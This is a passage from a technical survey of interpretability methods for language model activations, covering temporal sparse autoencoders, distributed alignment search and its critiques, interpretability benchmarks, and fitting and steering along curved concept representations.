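The effective dimension of language model activations rises as a text goes on, and the preceding 500 activations span a subspace that captures up to 80% of the current activation's variance. By comparison, 500 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would capture only about 22%.

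Temporal Feature Analysis, the team's alternative, splits each activation x into a predictable part and a new part. Both use the same dictionary D:

1. A linear map and a ReLU turn the current activation and all earlier ones into codes, ReLU(Dᵀx).
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and combines the earlier ones into a weighted average, *p*. This code can have any number of non-zero entries.
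3. The method subtracts D*p* from x, and a TopK or BatchTopK encoder turns the remainder into a sparse code, *n* = TopK(Dᵀ(x − D*p*)).
4. The reconstruction is D(*p* + *n*). Training minimises its squared error, with a sparsity constraint on *n* alone.

Calling *p* "predictable" slightly overstates the case, because the current activation x helps determine the weights in step 2. The method looks for the part of x that can be reconstructed from earlier tokens, which is easier than forecasting x from those tokens alone.

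On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part. The predictable part is therefore large but changes little, and the sparse code still carries most of what distinguishes one token from another.

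The split separates slowly changing information from quickly changing information. Lubana and colleagues divided each story's activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, then scored how closely each code's similarity pattern matched that of each half, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow half and 0.18 for the fast half, while a TopK SAE scored 0.35 and 0.54. In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, which was not generally true of SAE codes. In chats, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's.

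The results on grammar are harder to interpret. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, though a reader first takes it for a noun. The predictable codes for the subject and the verb were about as similar in such sentences as in unambiguous versions, whereas SAE codes varied. The team takes this as a sign that the predictable code captures the correct structure. But a code that changes slowly would make neighbouring phrases look alike in any sentence, so smoothness alone might produce the same result.

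One experiment tested whether the codes causally affect the model's predictions. Gemma was given a random walk across a 3-by-3 grid of words, written as a string of those words. A PCA plot of the predictable codes reproduced the grid. Replacing the final token's representation with that of another word shifted the model's predictions to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine words. SAE codes essentially never produced this shift, but the new part of the code did for two of the same four words.

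The drawback is that most of the activation's length ends up in *p*, which nobody has broken down into named units. Researchers can label the latents of *n* as they would an SAE's, but they have mostly studied *p* through plots and similarity maps. Training can also fail. In Llama, the sparse part often dominated and left the predictable part unused until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK, and at a deep layer the predictable part never became dominant.

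### Temporal SAEs and learned timescales

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) makes a milder change that keeps the whole code sparse. It reserves 20% of the latents for slowly changing information and adds a loss that makes their values more similar on neighbouring tokens than on tokens from different texts. The comparison with other texts stops the latents from staying constant. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE, and its latents were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and at steering text without making it incoherent. The choice of timescale affects what the latents represent. When the loss compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, probes recovered more about which text a token came from and less about its part of speech.

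Two papers question that choice. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) argues that conceptual latents often activate at scattered positions rather than smoothly from one token to the next, and trains SAEs on the average activation over a whole span instead. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the neighbour loss to video and finds that it competes with reconstruction for the limited number of active latents.

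Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object to deciding in advance which part of the code should be slow. They first showed that ordinary SAE latents already contain traces of persistence. After a latent activates, later activations stay aligned with its direction, and the alignment fades more slowly in real documents than in sentences stitched together from different ones. The independence assumption thus doesn't prevent an SAE from finding persistent features, but the SAE has no way to carry them forward. Their method gives each latent *j* a state *h* that decays at a learned rate:

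*h*ⱼ(t) = λⱼ*h*ⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)*a*ⱼ(t)

*a*ⱼ(t) is the latent's sparse activation at token t, and λⱼ is the latent's persistence, unrelated to the L1 penalty. Without new input, the state halves in about 7 tokens when λⱼ = 0.9 and in about 69 when λⱼ = 0.99. The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states, which have more non-zero entries than the sparse activations that feed them.

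Most latents became fast during training, and a small minority became slow. A probe using only the slowest latents identified the current subject almost as well as one using latents selected with subject labels. The method adds about 16,000 parameters, while the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis adds roughly a billion. Luo and colleagues report that the method also reconstructs activations more accurately on an equal budget. Each slow state still belongs to one latent with one direction, so researchers can trace it back to the tokens that produced it, which is much harder with a dense code that mixes all earlier tokens. The evidence so far comes mainly from two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

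## Finding a subspace by intervention

SAEs and their variants learn units from activations alone, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each unit means. They can instead start by naming a variable that the network might compute, such as whether two objects match, and then look for a subspace that changes the output as predicted when its contents are swapped between inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies such methods as "what-then-where".

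### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which works as follows:

1. Write a causal model, a small program that solves the task and has a named intermediate variable.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions *k* for the variable.
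3. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R, which turns an activation x into rotated coordinates Rx.
4. Run the network on a base input and a source input, giving activations x and x′. Replace the first *k* coordinates of Rx with those of Rx′, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation on the base input.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model, by running it on the base input with the variable set to its value on the source input.
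6. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the two outputs agree, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

If the first *k* rows of R form the columns of V, step 4 replaces x with x + VVᵀ(x′ − x). This is an ordinary interchange intervention, except that training chooses the subspace. The loss is

L(R) = Σ CE(N(b, s), A(b, s)), summed over base inputs b and source inputs s

where N and A are the outputs of the network and the causal model after the swap. CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the causal model's answer. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the two answers match. DAS can also align several variables at once, each with its own group of rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining coordinates as a "behavioral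 null-space", which should have no effect on the task.

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs of 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The causal model stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and we replace the base value of p with the source value. Both variables are now 1, so the answer should change to "true".

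| What we swap | h₁ and h₂ afterwards | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.34, 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| The neuron h₁ | 0.60, 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| The first rotated coordinate | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The neurons hold p and q rotated by 20°, so undoing the rotation recovers p and q. Swapping the neuron h₁ gives the right answer on 15 of the 16 possible pairs, an IIA of 94%, while swapping the rotated coordinate gives the right answer on all 16.

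### Looking inside a subspace

Geiger and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (whether (w = x) = (y = z)). For a causal model with one variable for each pair, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while the best match using groups of neurons reached 73%. By the third layer, the IIA for DAS had fallen to about 50%, which is chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons into an answer. A causal model that stored the identity of the first object scored about 50% in every layer. These scores are for the pairs used in training.

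Even a perfect score doesn't show that a subspace holds only one piece of information. The team fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by one word. Using DAS, they found a subspace for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found a part that held the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace that seemed to hold the relation actually held the identities of the two words. On the equality network, the second rotation scored about 50%, so that network does seem to store the result of the comparison. Training a second rotation is a useful causal counterpart to the statistical test for reducible features.

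### Choosing the number of dimensions

The swap can fail because *k* is wrong. Suppose a model stores days on a circle, with the base day at (1, 0) and the source day at (0, 1). If *k* = 1 and we swap only the first coordinate, the result is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day. With *k* = 2, the swap copies both coordinates and produces the source day. If *k* is too large, the swap also copies information that should have stayed the same. Testing every *k* would require a separate DAS run for each value, up to 1,024 runs for an activation with 1,024 dimensions.

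Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed, learns *k* together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight

mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries. The weight is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. During training, the swapped coordinate is a mixture, (1 − mᵢ) times the base value plus mᵢ times the source value. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundaries, and for the final test the team rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

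The team applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with prompts that ask for "yes" only if a price lies between two bounds. For example, the base prompt might ask whether $3.50 is between $1.30 and $8.55, so the answer is yes. The source prompt might ask whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00. If a subspace stores whether the price is above the lower bound, copying its value from the source prompt into the base prompt should change the answer to no.

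Wu and colleagues compared four causal models that all solve the task perfectly, so behaviour alone could not have distinguished them. Alpaca answers 85% of the prompts correctly. A model that checks the lower bound and another that checks both bounds separately each reached an IIA of at least 85%, compared with about 50% for a random rotation. A model that computes the midpoint of the range and one that stores the range as a single variable peaked at around 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

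### Comparison with neurons, PCA and SAEs

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In one of its two tracks, each method supplies a featurizer and the features that hold a given variable, and the benchmark scores the effect of swapping those features. It uses four models, GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the tasks it can do.

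One MIB task uses questions about the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark about separating the attributes of an entity. If we copy the continent from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. Half the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so a method that copies everything does badly. In two-digit addition, the variable is whether a 1 is carried. Copying its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Two multiple-choice tasks separate the position of the correct answer from its letter. A fifth task, used only with GPT-2, concerns names in a sentence.

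For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, the team trained a mask to choose which units to swap, so these methods also learned from labelled pairs. The table gives IIA in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows are later entries reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 | Answer position |
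|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |
| Principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) |
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
| Neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | 53 (65) | – |
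| DAS with tanh and an extra network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | – | 81 (94) |

DAS did best of the original methods on nearly every variable, as expected, because it is the only one of them that trains its directions on the swaps. More surprisingly, SAE latents were generally no better than raw neurons. Fragmentation could cause this, since a mask would have to include every piece of a feature, but the benchmark doesn't test for the cause.

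The two later entries, both from one team, extend DAS. One passes the rotated features through tanh, a function that squashes numbers into the range −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network used only during training. On RAVEL they raised the average for Llama by 8 to 12 points, but the tanh version did not improve results for the carried 1. The new entries changed which method ranked first, but DAS, neurons and SAEs stayed in the same order relative to each other. Researchers have since used these benchmarks to score mixtures of factor analysers, which divide activation space without labels.

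No method found good evidence for the carried 1. In Gemma 2 2B, which reads each digit as a separate token, all the scores were near chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry at all, or may store the 1 in a form that a flat subspace can't isolate.

### Dormant pathways

A successful swap shows that the subspace can control the output, but the network may not normally use that subspace to do so. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen.

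A layer might have two coordinates, one disconnected and one dormant. The disconnected coordinate is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. The dormant coordinate would change the output if it varied, but it is always 0. If the base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0), the difference between them is (2, 0). A swap along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) projects this difference onto v, which gives (1, 1), and adds the result to the base activation, which gives (0, 1).

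| What we swap | Activation afterwards | Second coordinate, which the output reads |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal swap has an effect. It uses the variation in the disconnected coordinate to push the dormant one to a value it never takes on real inputs. DAS would select this direction because its loss depends only on the output.

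Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one name as the giver of a present and stops just before the recipient. If John is the giver, the model should predict "Mary". It does this partly by tracking which name came first. The team used DAS to find one direction for this order in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations and only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

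The team proposed splitting a direction into the part that later weights can read and the part they can't, then swapping along each part separately. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average.

| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
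| Readable part of the direction | 14% | 128% |
| Unreadable part | 0% | 14% |

In the residual stream, the readable part produces nearly all of the intervention's effect. In the MLP, removing the unreadable part eliminates most of the effect, although that part has no effect alone. A second check is to compare how much activations vary along each part on ordinary inputs, since a dormant part should hardly vary.

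*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes both the evidence and the word "illusion". The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4% of pairs, compared with about 70% for the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component matters if it removes half of the preference, even if it can't flip the answer alone, because several components can contribute. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, where the direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Like them, I would not expect such a direction to work on other facts.

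Wu and colleagues' technical objection is to the diagnostic itself. Makelov and colleagues had used an example network that copies its input x through three neurons, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron carries the signal. If x = 1 and the source value is 5, swapping along the third neuron gives 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along its readable part gives only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the third neuron. However, their calculation leaves the readable part at its original length, which is less than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as a projection requires, gives 5. The readable part of the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles.

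The remaining disagreement is about what such directions mean. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should find. Makelov and colleagues had already objected that almost any MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a direction, and they found it implausible that all these layers represent the variable.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler reference point, which is to swap the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the direction that raises it fastest. For small changes, swapping along a unit direction v has the effect

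(w · v)(v · Δ)

and swapping the whole activation has the effect w · Δ. The effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. If the angle between w and Δ is θ, the best single direction lies halfway between them, and its effect relative to the whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. At 90°, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still does. This is the dormant pathway case.

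DAS with a cross-entropy loss tends towards this halfway direction because the loss keeps falling as the effect grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models at the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state is equivalent to replacing the input. DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state swap on almost all tasks, and in one sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B its effect was three times as large. Training the direction to match the true effect, instead of to maximise the new answer's probability, removed most of the excess. The same pattern appears in GPT-2's residual stream, where the DAS direction removed 141% of the preference, compared with 124% for the whole activation.

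A larger effect is therefore poor evidence that DAS has isolated a variable more cleanly. This is less of a problem for RAVEL, because the answer should stay the same on half its prompts, and a direction that simply has a large effect on the output would fail those.

### Unrestricted maps

DAS allows only rotations, so each variable must occupy a flat subspace, but the definition of a causal abstraction does not require this. R could be replaced with any invertible function, including one that bends the space, and it would still be possible to swap coordinates and map back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible function is allowed, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it solves.

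The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs always produce different activations. Every layer must also have some activation that leads to each possible output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions, the map can do the calculation that the researcher meant to attribute to the network. Roughly, it identifies the input from its activation, calculates the algorithm's variable, and stores the result in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, it can send the new coordinates to an activation that produces the required answer.

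The team tested how far this happens in practice, using invertible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, rotations did worse in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but the non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. The non-linear maps also scored above 80% on an untrained network. The language model Pythia 410M learns the task with the two names only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every step, including before training began. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. However, on the equality task, the non-linear maps could not align the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, probably because they were too small.

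These results are fairly reassuring for flat subspaces, because a rotation is much less able to produce a computation that the network doesn't perform. It still can to some extent, since IIA rose above chance when Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input.

A rotation can be enough even when a representation is curved. The weekday circle lies in a plane, so a rotation with *k* = 2 can swap the whole point without using the fact that the days form a circle. A rotation may not be enough when two variables share one curved surface. Suppose colours lie on a bowl whose height is the square of its radius, with hue as the angle around the bowl and lightness as the height. If the base colour has radius 1 and height 1, and the source has radius 2 and height 4, replacing the base's two horizontal coordinates with the source's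 gives radius 2 and height 1. This point has the new hue but is no longer on the bowl. A map to angle and height could swap the hue alone, but a researcher who uses such a map has to show that the result reflects the network's representation and isn't produced by the map itself.

One reply to the dilemma is to require that the map generalise to new data. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues obtained their high scores on held-out pairs, so testing on new examples of the same task is not strict enough. A stricter test is to change the kind of prompt, and Wu and colleagues report that their alignment in Alpaca still held when they changed the inputs and instructions.

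Another reply is to restrict the map and report how complex it is, or to run the same search on an untrained network as a control. Researchers who train probes have argued over similar controls for years without agreeing on one. Arad and colleagues raise the same concern about the benchmark's non-linear entries and ask for more checks that the variable is in the model and not in the featurizer.

Restricting the map to rotations also assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have some. This is only weak evidence for the assumption, because most searches have used linear tools.

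### Alignments that hold on some inputs

Because IIA is an average, a score of 65% for the carried 1 could mean that the subspace works imperfectly on all inputs, or that it works perfectly on some and fails on the rest. The score is also an estimate from a sample of pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical guarantees for such estimates that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops collecting data.

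*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for the inputs on which an alignment holds exactly. It treats inputs as the points of a graph and links two of them if swaps between them give the predicted answer for every variable in the causal model. Within a group of inputs that are all linked to one another, the causal model describes the network without exceptions.

In the "p and q" network, with the neurons h₁ and h₂ standing for p and q, the only two inputs without a link are (0, 1) and (1, 1). If we leave out either one, every swap among the remaining three inputs succeeds. The graph thus shows the researcher which pair of inputs fails and needs explaining, whereas an IIA of 94% alone would suggest a slightly noisy match.

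## Fitting a shape to a known concept and steering along it

Distributed alignment search can find a subspace that holds a variable, but it does not show how its values are arranged there. Dates stored in a plane, for example, might form a ring, a line or a few clusters. If researchers can label each input with its value, they can compare these arrangements and then steer along the fitted shape.

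### Comparing candidate shapes

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tests shapes that the researcher proposes:

1. Collect activations from many prompts and give each one a label. For dates, the label y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December.
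2. Choose a formula d(yᵢ, yⱼ) for the distance between two labels. Each formula describes a shape.
3. Fit a matrix W that projects the activations into three dimensions and makes the distances between them match the formula. Training minimises Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)².
4. Calculate the remaining mismatch, called stress, on activations left out of the fit: S = Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σd(yᵢ, yⱼ)².
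5. Repeat this for every formula and compare the stress.

The formulas disagree most about distant labels. In the table, δ is the difference between two labels.

| Shape | Formula | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 1 if the labels differ | 1 | 1 |

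Only the circle puts the end of the year next to the beginning. Logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle use log y instead of y, which makes the step from one day to ten as long as the step from ten days to a hundred.

The team wrote prompts that give a date, time or duration for each of three people and then ask, for example, who took a bus first. They tested five instruction-tuned models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B, and three base models.

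| Subject of the question | Most common best shape | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 8 of 8 |
| Warm or cold time of year | Clusters | 4 of 8 |
| Length of an event | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| How often an event recurs | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| Date of a historical event | Semicircle | 6 of 8 |
| Time of day | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 8 of 8 |

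The shape depends on the question as well as the data. With the same birthdays in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the final token formed a circle when the question was about who was oldest and clusters when it was about who was born in summer. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map.

SMDS does not find a good fit in arbitrary data. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels in one task, −log S (higher is better) fell from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5. But rival shapes often had similar scores, and the team needed 500 rounds of resampling to show that the small differences were consistent. One set of points can also fit several shapes, because W may discard whatever doesn't match. For example, a helix looks like a circle from one end, but from the side its points lie in order along an axis. The team suggests that models may hold several valid arrangements at once. They also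 warn that the logarithmic lines could be an artefact, since the durations in their prompts were spaced logarithmically.

To test whether a model uses these subspaces, the team added random noise to the activation at the last token of the date or time, in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in just the two dimensions SMDS had found lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but little evidence about the shape, because noise would damage the date information in that plane whether the dates formed a ring, a line or clusters.

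### Roles and fillers

Some known concepts are structures rather than quantities. If a model simply added up word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test a formula that keeps them apart. It gives each element, or filler, a vector fᵢ and each position, or role, a vector rᵢ, and approximates the activation as

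W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the table of all products of an entry of fᵢ with an entry of rᵢ. Their procedure, DISCOVER, learns the vectors, W and b from activations. It then feeds the approximation to the rest of the network in place of the real activation and checks whether the output is still correct.

For small networks that reverse lists of letters, the output was correct at least 99.98% of the time when each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. Roles based only on position from the left did poorly, so the formula doesn't fit every choice of roles. The team also found approximations of this kind in seven language models. By changing the role of "clever" in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they made a model behave as though the lawyer were the clever one.

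The researcher has to propose the roles, much as an SMDS user proposes the distances. A good result shows that the formula captures what the rest of the network needs, but the proposed roles may be more detailed than those the network uses. For example, roles that count positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves it. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with paths along a fitted curve:

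1. Ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the activations at layer 28, close to the output.
2. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and average those for questions with the same answer, which gives one centroid per day.
3. Fit a smooth curve s(u) through the centroids in calendar order, where u is the position along the curve.
4. To steer from Monday to Thursday, replace the activation with s(u) and move u from Monday's position to Thursday's in small steps.

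Linear steering instead replaces the activation with (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, where h₀ and h₁ are the two centroids and t rises from 0 to 1.

Along the curve, the model's answer moved smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

The team also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and used it for three comparisons, which they repeated for months, letters and ages. The first compares distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The second measures how far steering pushes the outputs away from that curve, so lower numbers mean more ordinary outputs. For the third, they reversed the experiment by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it,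 without giving the search the activation curve. The R² values measure how closely the activations they found follow the activation curve, and how closely a straight line does.

| Task | Correlation of distances: curve / straight | Departure from ordinary outputs: curve / straight | R² with activation curve: reverse search / straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
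| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the values. Suppose the seven days were all equally far apart instead of arranged in a circle. A curve through them in calendar order would still have seven roughly equal steps, and so would a curve through seven equally distinct outputs. Distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly.

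The fitted shape can also have more than one coordinate. When the team gave the model random walks on a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words, they could fit a curved sheet to the activations and steer the horizontal position without changing the vertical one, or the reverse.

They then applied the method to a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve of positions moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering along the straight path produced images of a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, the team calculated these "outputs" from how close each activation was to the average activation for each position, so the images are more independent evidence than the correlations.

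### Beliefs and pictures

Steering in a straight line can also change something the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the team varied the mean from 300 to 700 with a fixed standard deviation of 100, the final-layer activations traced a curve. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 raised the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve raised the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

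Whether the straight path is unnatural depends on what it is compared with. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A broad prediction halfway between the two means is a mistake if the goal is to change only the mean, but it resembles predictions the model makes without steering.

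The team also trained linear probes for separate values of the mean and reported that they could accurately estimate a missing probe from its neighbours. A public reproduction confirmed the curves and steering results, but its estimated probes matched the trained ones much less closely than the team had reported, even when it used the team's code.

Pictures make it possible to observe the states between two endpoints. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models, with sets of five ordered descriptions, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. Their method, KANSteer, learns a function that assigns each activation x a position z and another, γ, that turns positions into points on a curve. Steering by an amount α then adds

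γ(z + α) − γ(z)

to the activation. If the curve is straight, this is the same vector everywhere, as in ordinary steering. If it bends, the vector depends on the starting point.

With linear steering, hair tended to stay straight and then suddenly become curly, while KANSteer produced wavy hair in between. The changes in activation predicted by KANSteer's curve for hair had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the real ones, compared with 0.20 for a straight line. Across all concepts, the averages were closer, at 0.55 for the curve and 0.37 for the line, and the curve still left 47% of the variation between descriptions unexplained, compared with 62% for the line.

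The team also fitted both methods to only the first three descriptions and steered towards all five. KANSteer's images were again closer to those the model generates from the descriptions themselves. This is a stricter test than passing through known points, because neither method was fitted to examples of curly or coily hair.

### Whether the model uses the curve

Replacing an activation with a typical one for Wednesday should make a model answer "Wednesday" however it arranges the days. A curve through the centroids in calendar order will therefore tend to produce the days in that order, and a curve through the same centroids in alphabetical order would probably produce them alphabetically. Curvature may not matter much either, since a path of straight segments between neighbouring weekdays stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre and would probably work almost as well as the smooth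 curve. Comparisons with shuffled and segmented paths would separate the effect of the shape from the effect of passing through typical activations.

The reverse search is better evidence because it could have found quite different activations that give the same outputs. But its target outputs already went through the values in order, and it was limited to the first 32 principal components of the task's activations. The R² of 0.47 for ages also leaves about half of the path's variation unmatched.

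Successful steering thus shows that the path stays near activations the model normally produces. To show that the model uses position on the curve as a variable, researchers would have to change that position before a calculation and check that the result changes to match. Engels and colleagues did this in the weekday plane by changing the position for the starting day in calendar sums, but those sums require only seven distinct points. Gupta and colleagues found that activations from ordinary text leave the space between those points empty. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments steer the output directly, and leave intermediate variables to future work.

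They also suggest that fitting curves to natural activations could help with the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps. The restriction helps because a smooth curve through a few averages is far less flexible than a large invertible network. The researcher still influences the result, though, because the labels determine the order of the points.

### Explanations that keep concepts linear

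Straight steering vectors can also fail for reasons unrelated to curved concepts. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep each concept as a fixed direction but allow the directions to overlap. For a given prompt, they define an axis from the original activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely points exactly along this axis. The part of the vector perpendicular to the axis helps if it contains more of the target concept and interferes if it contains more of other concepts. The cylinder consists of the axis and a plane perpendicular to it, in which some sectors favour the concept and others suppress it.

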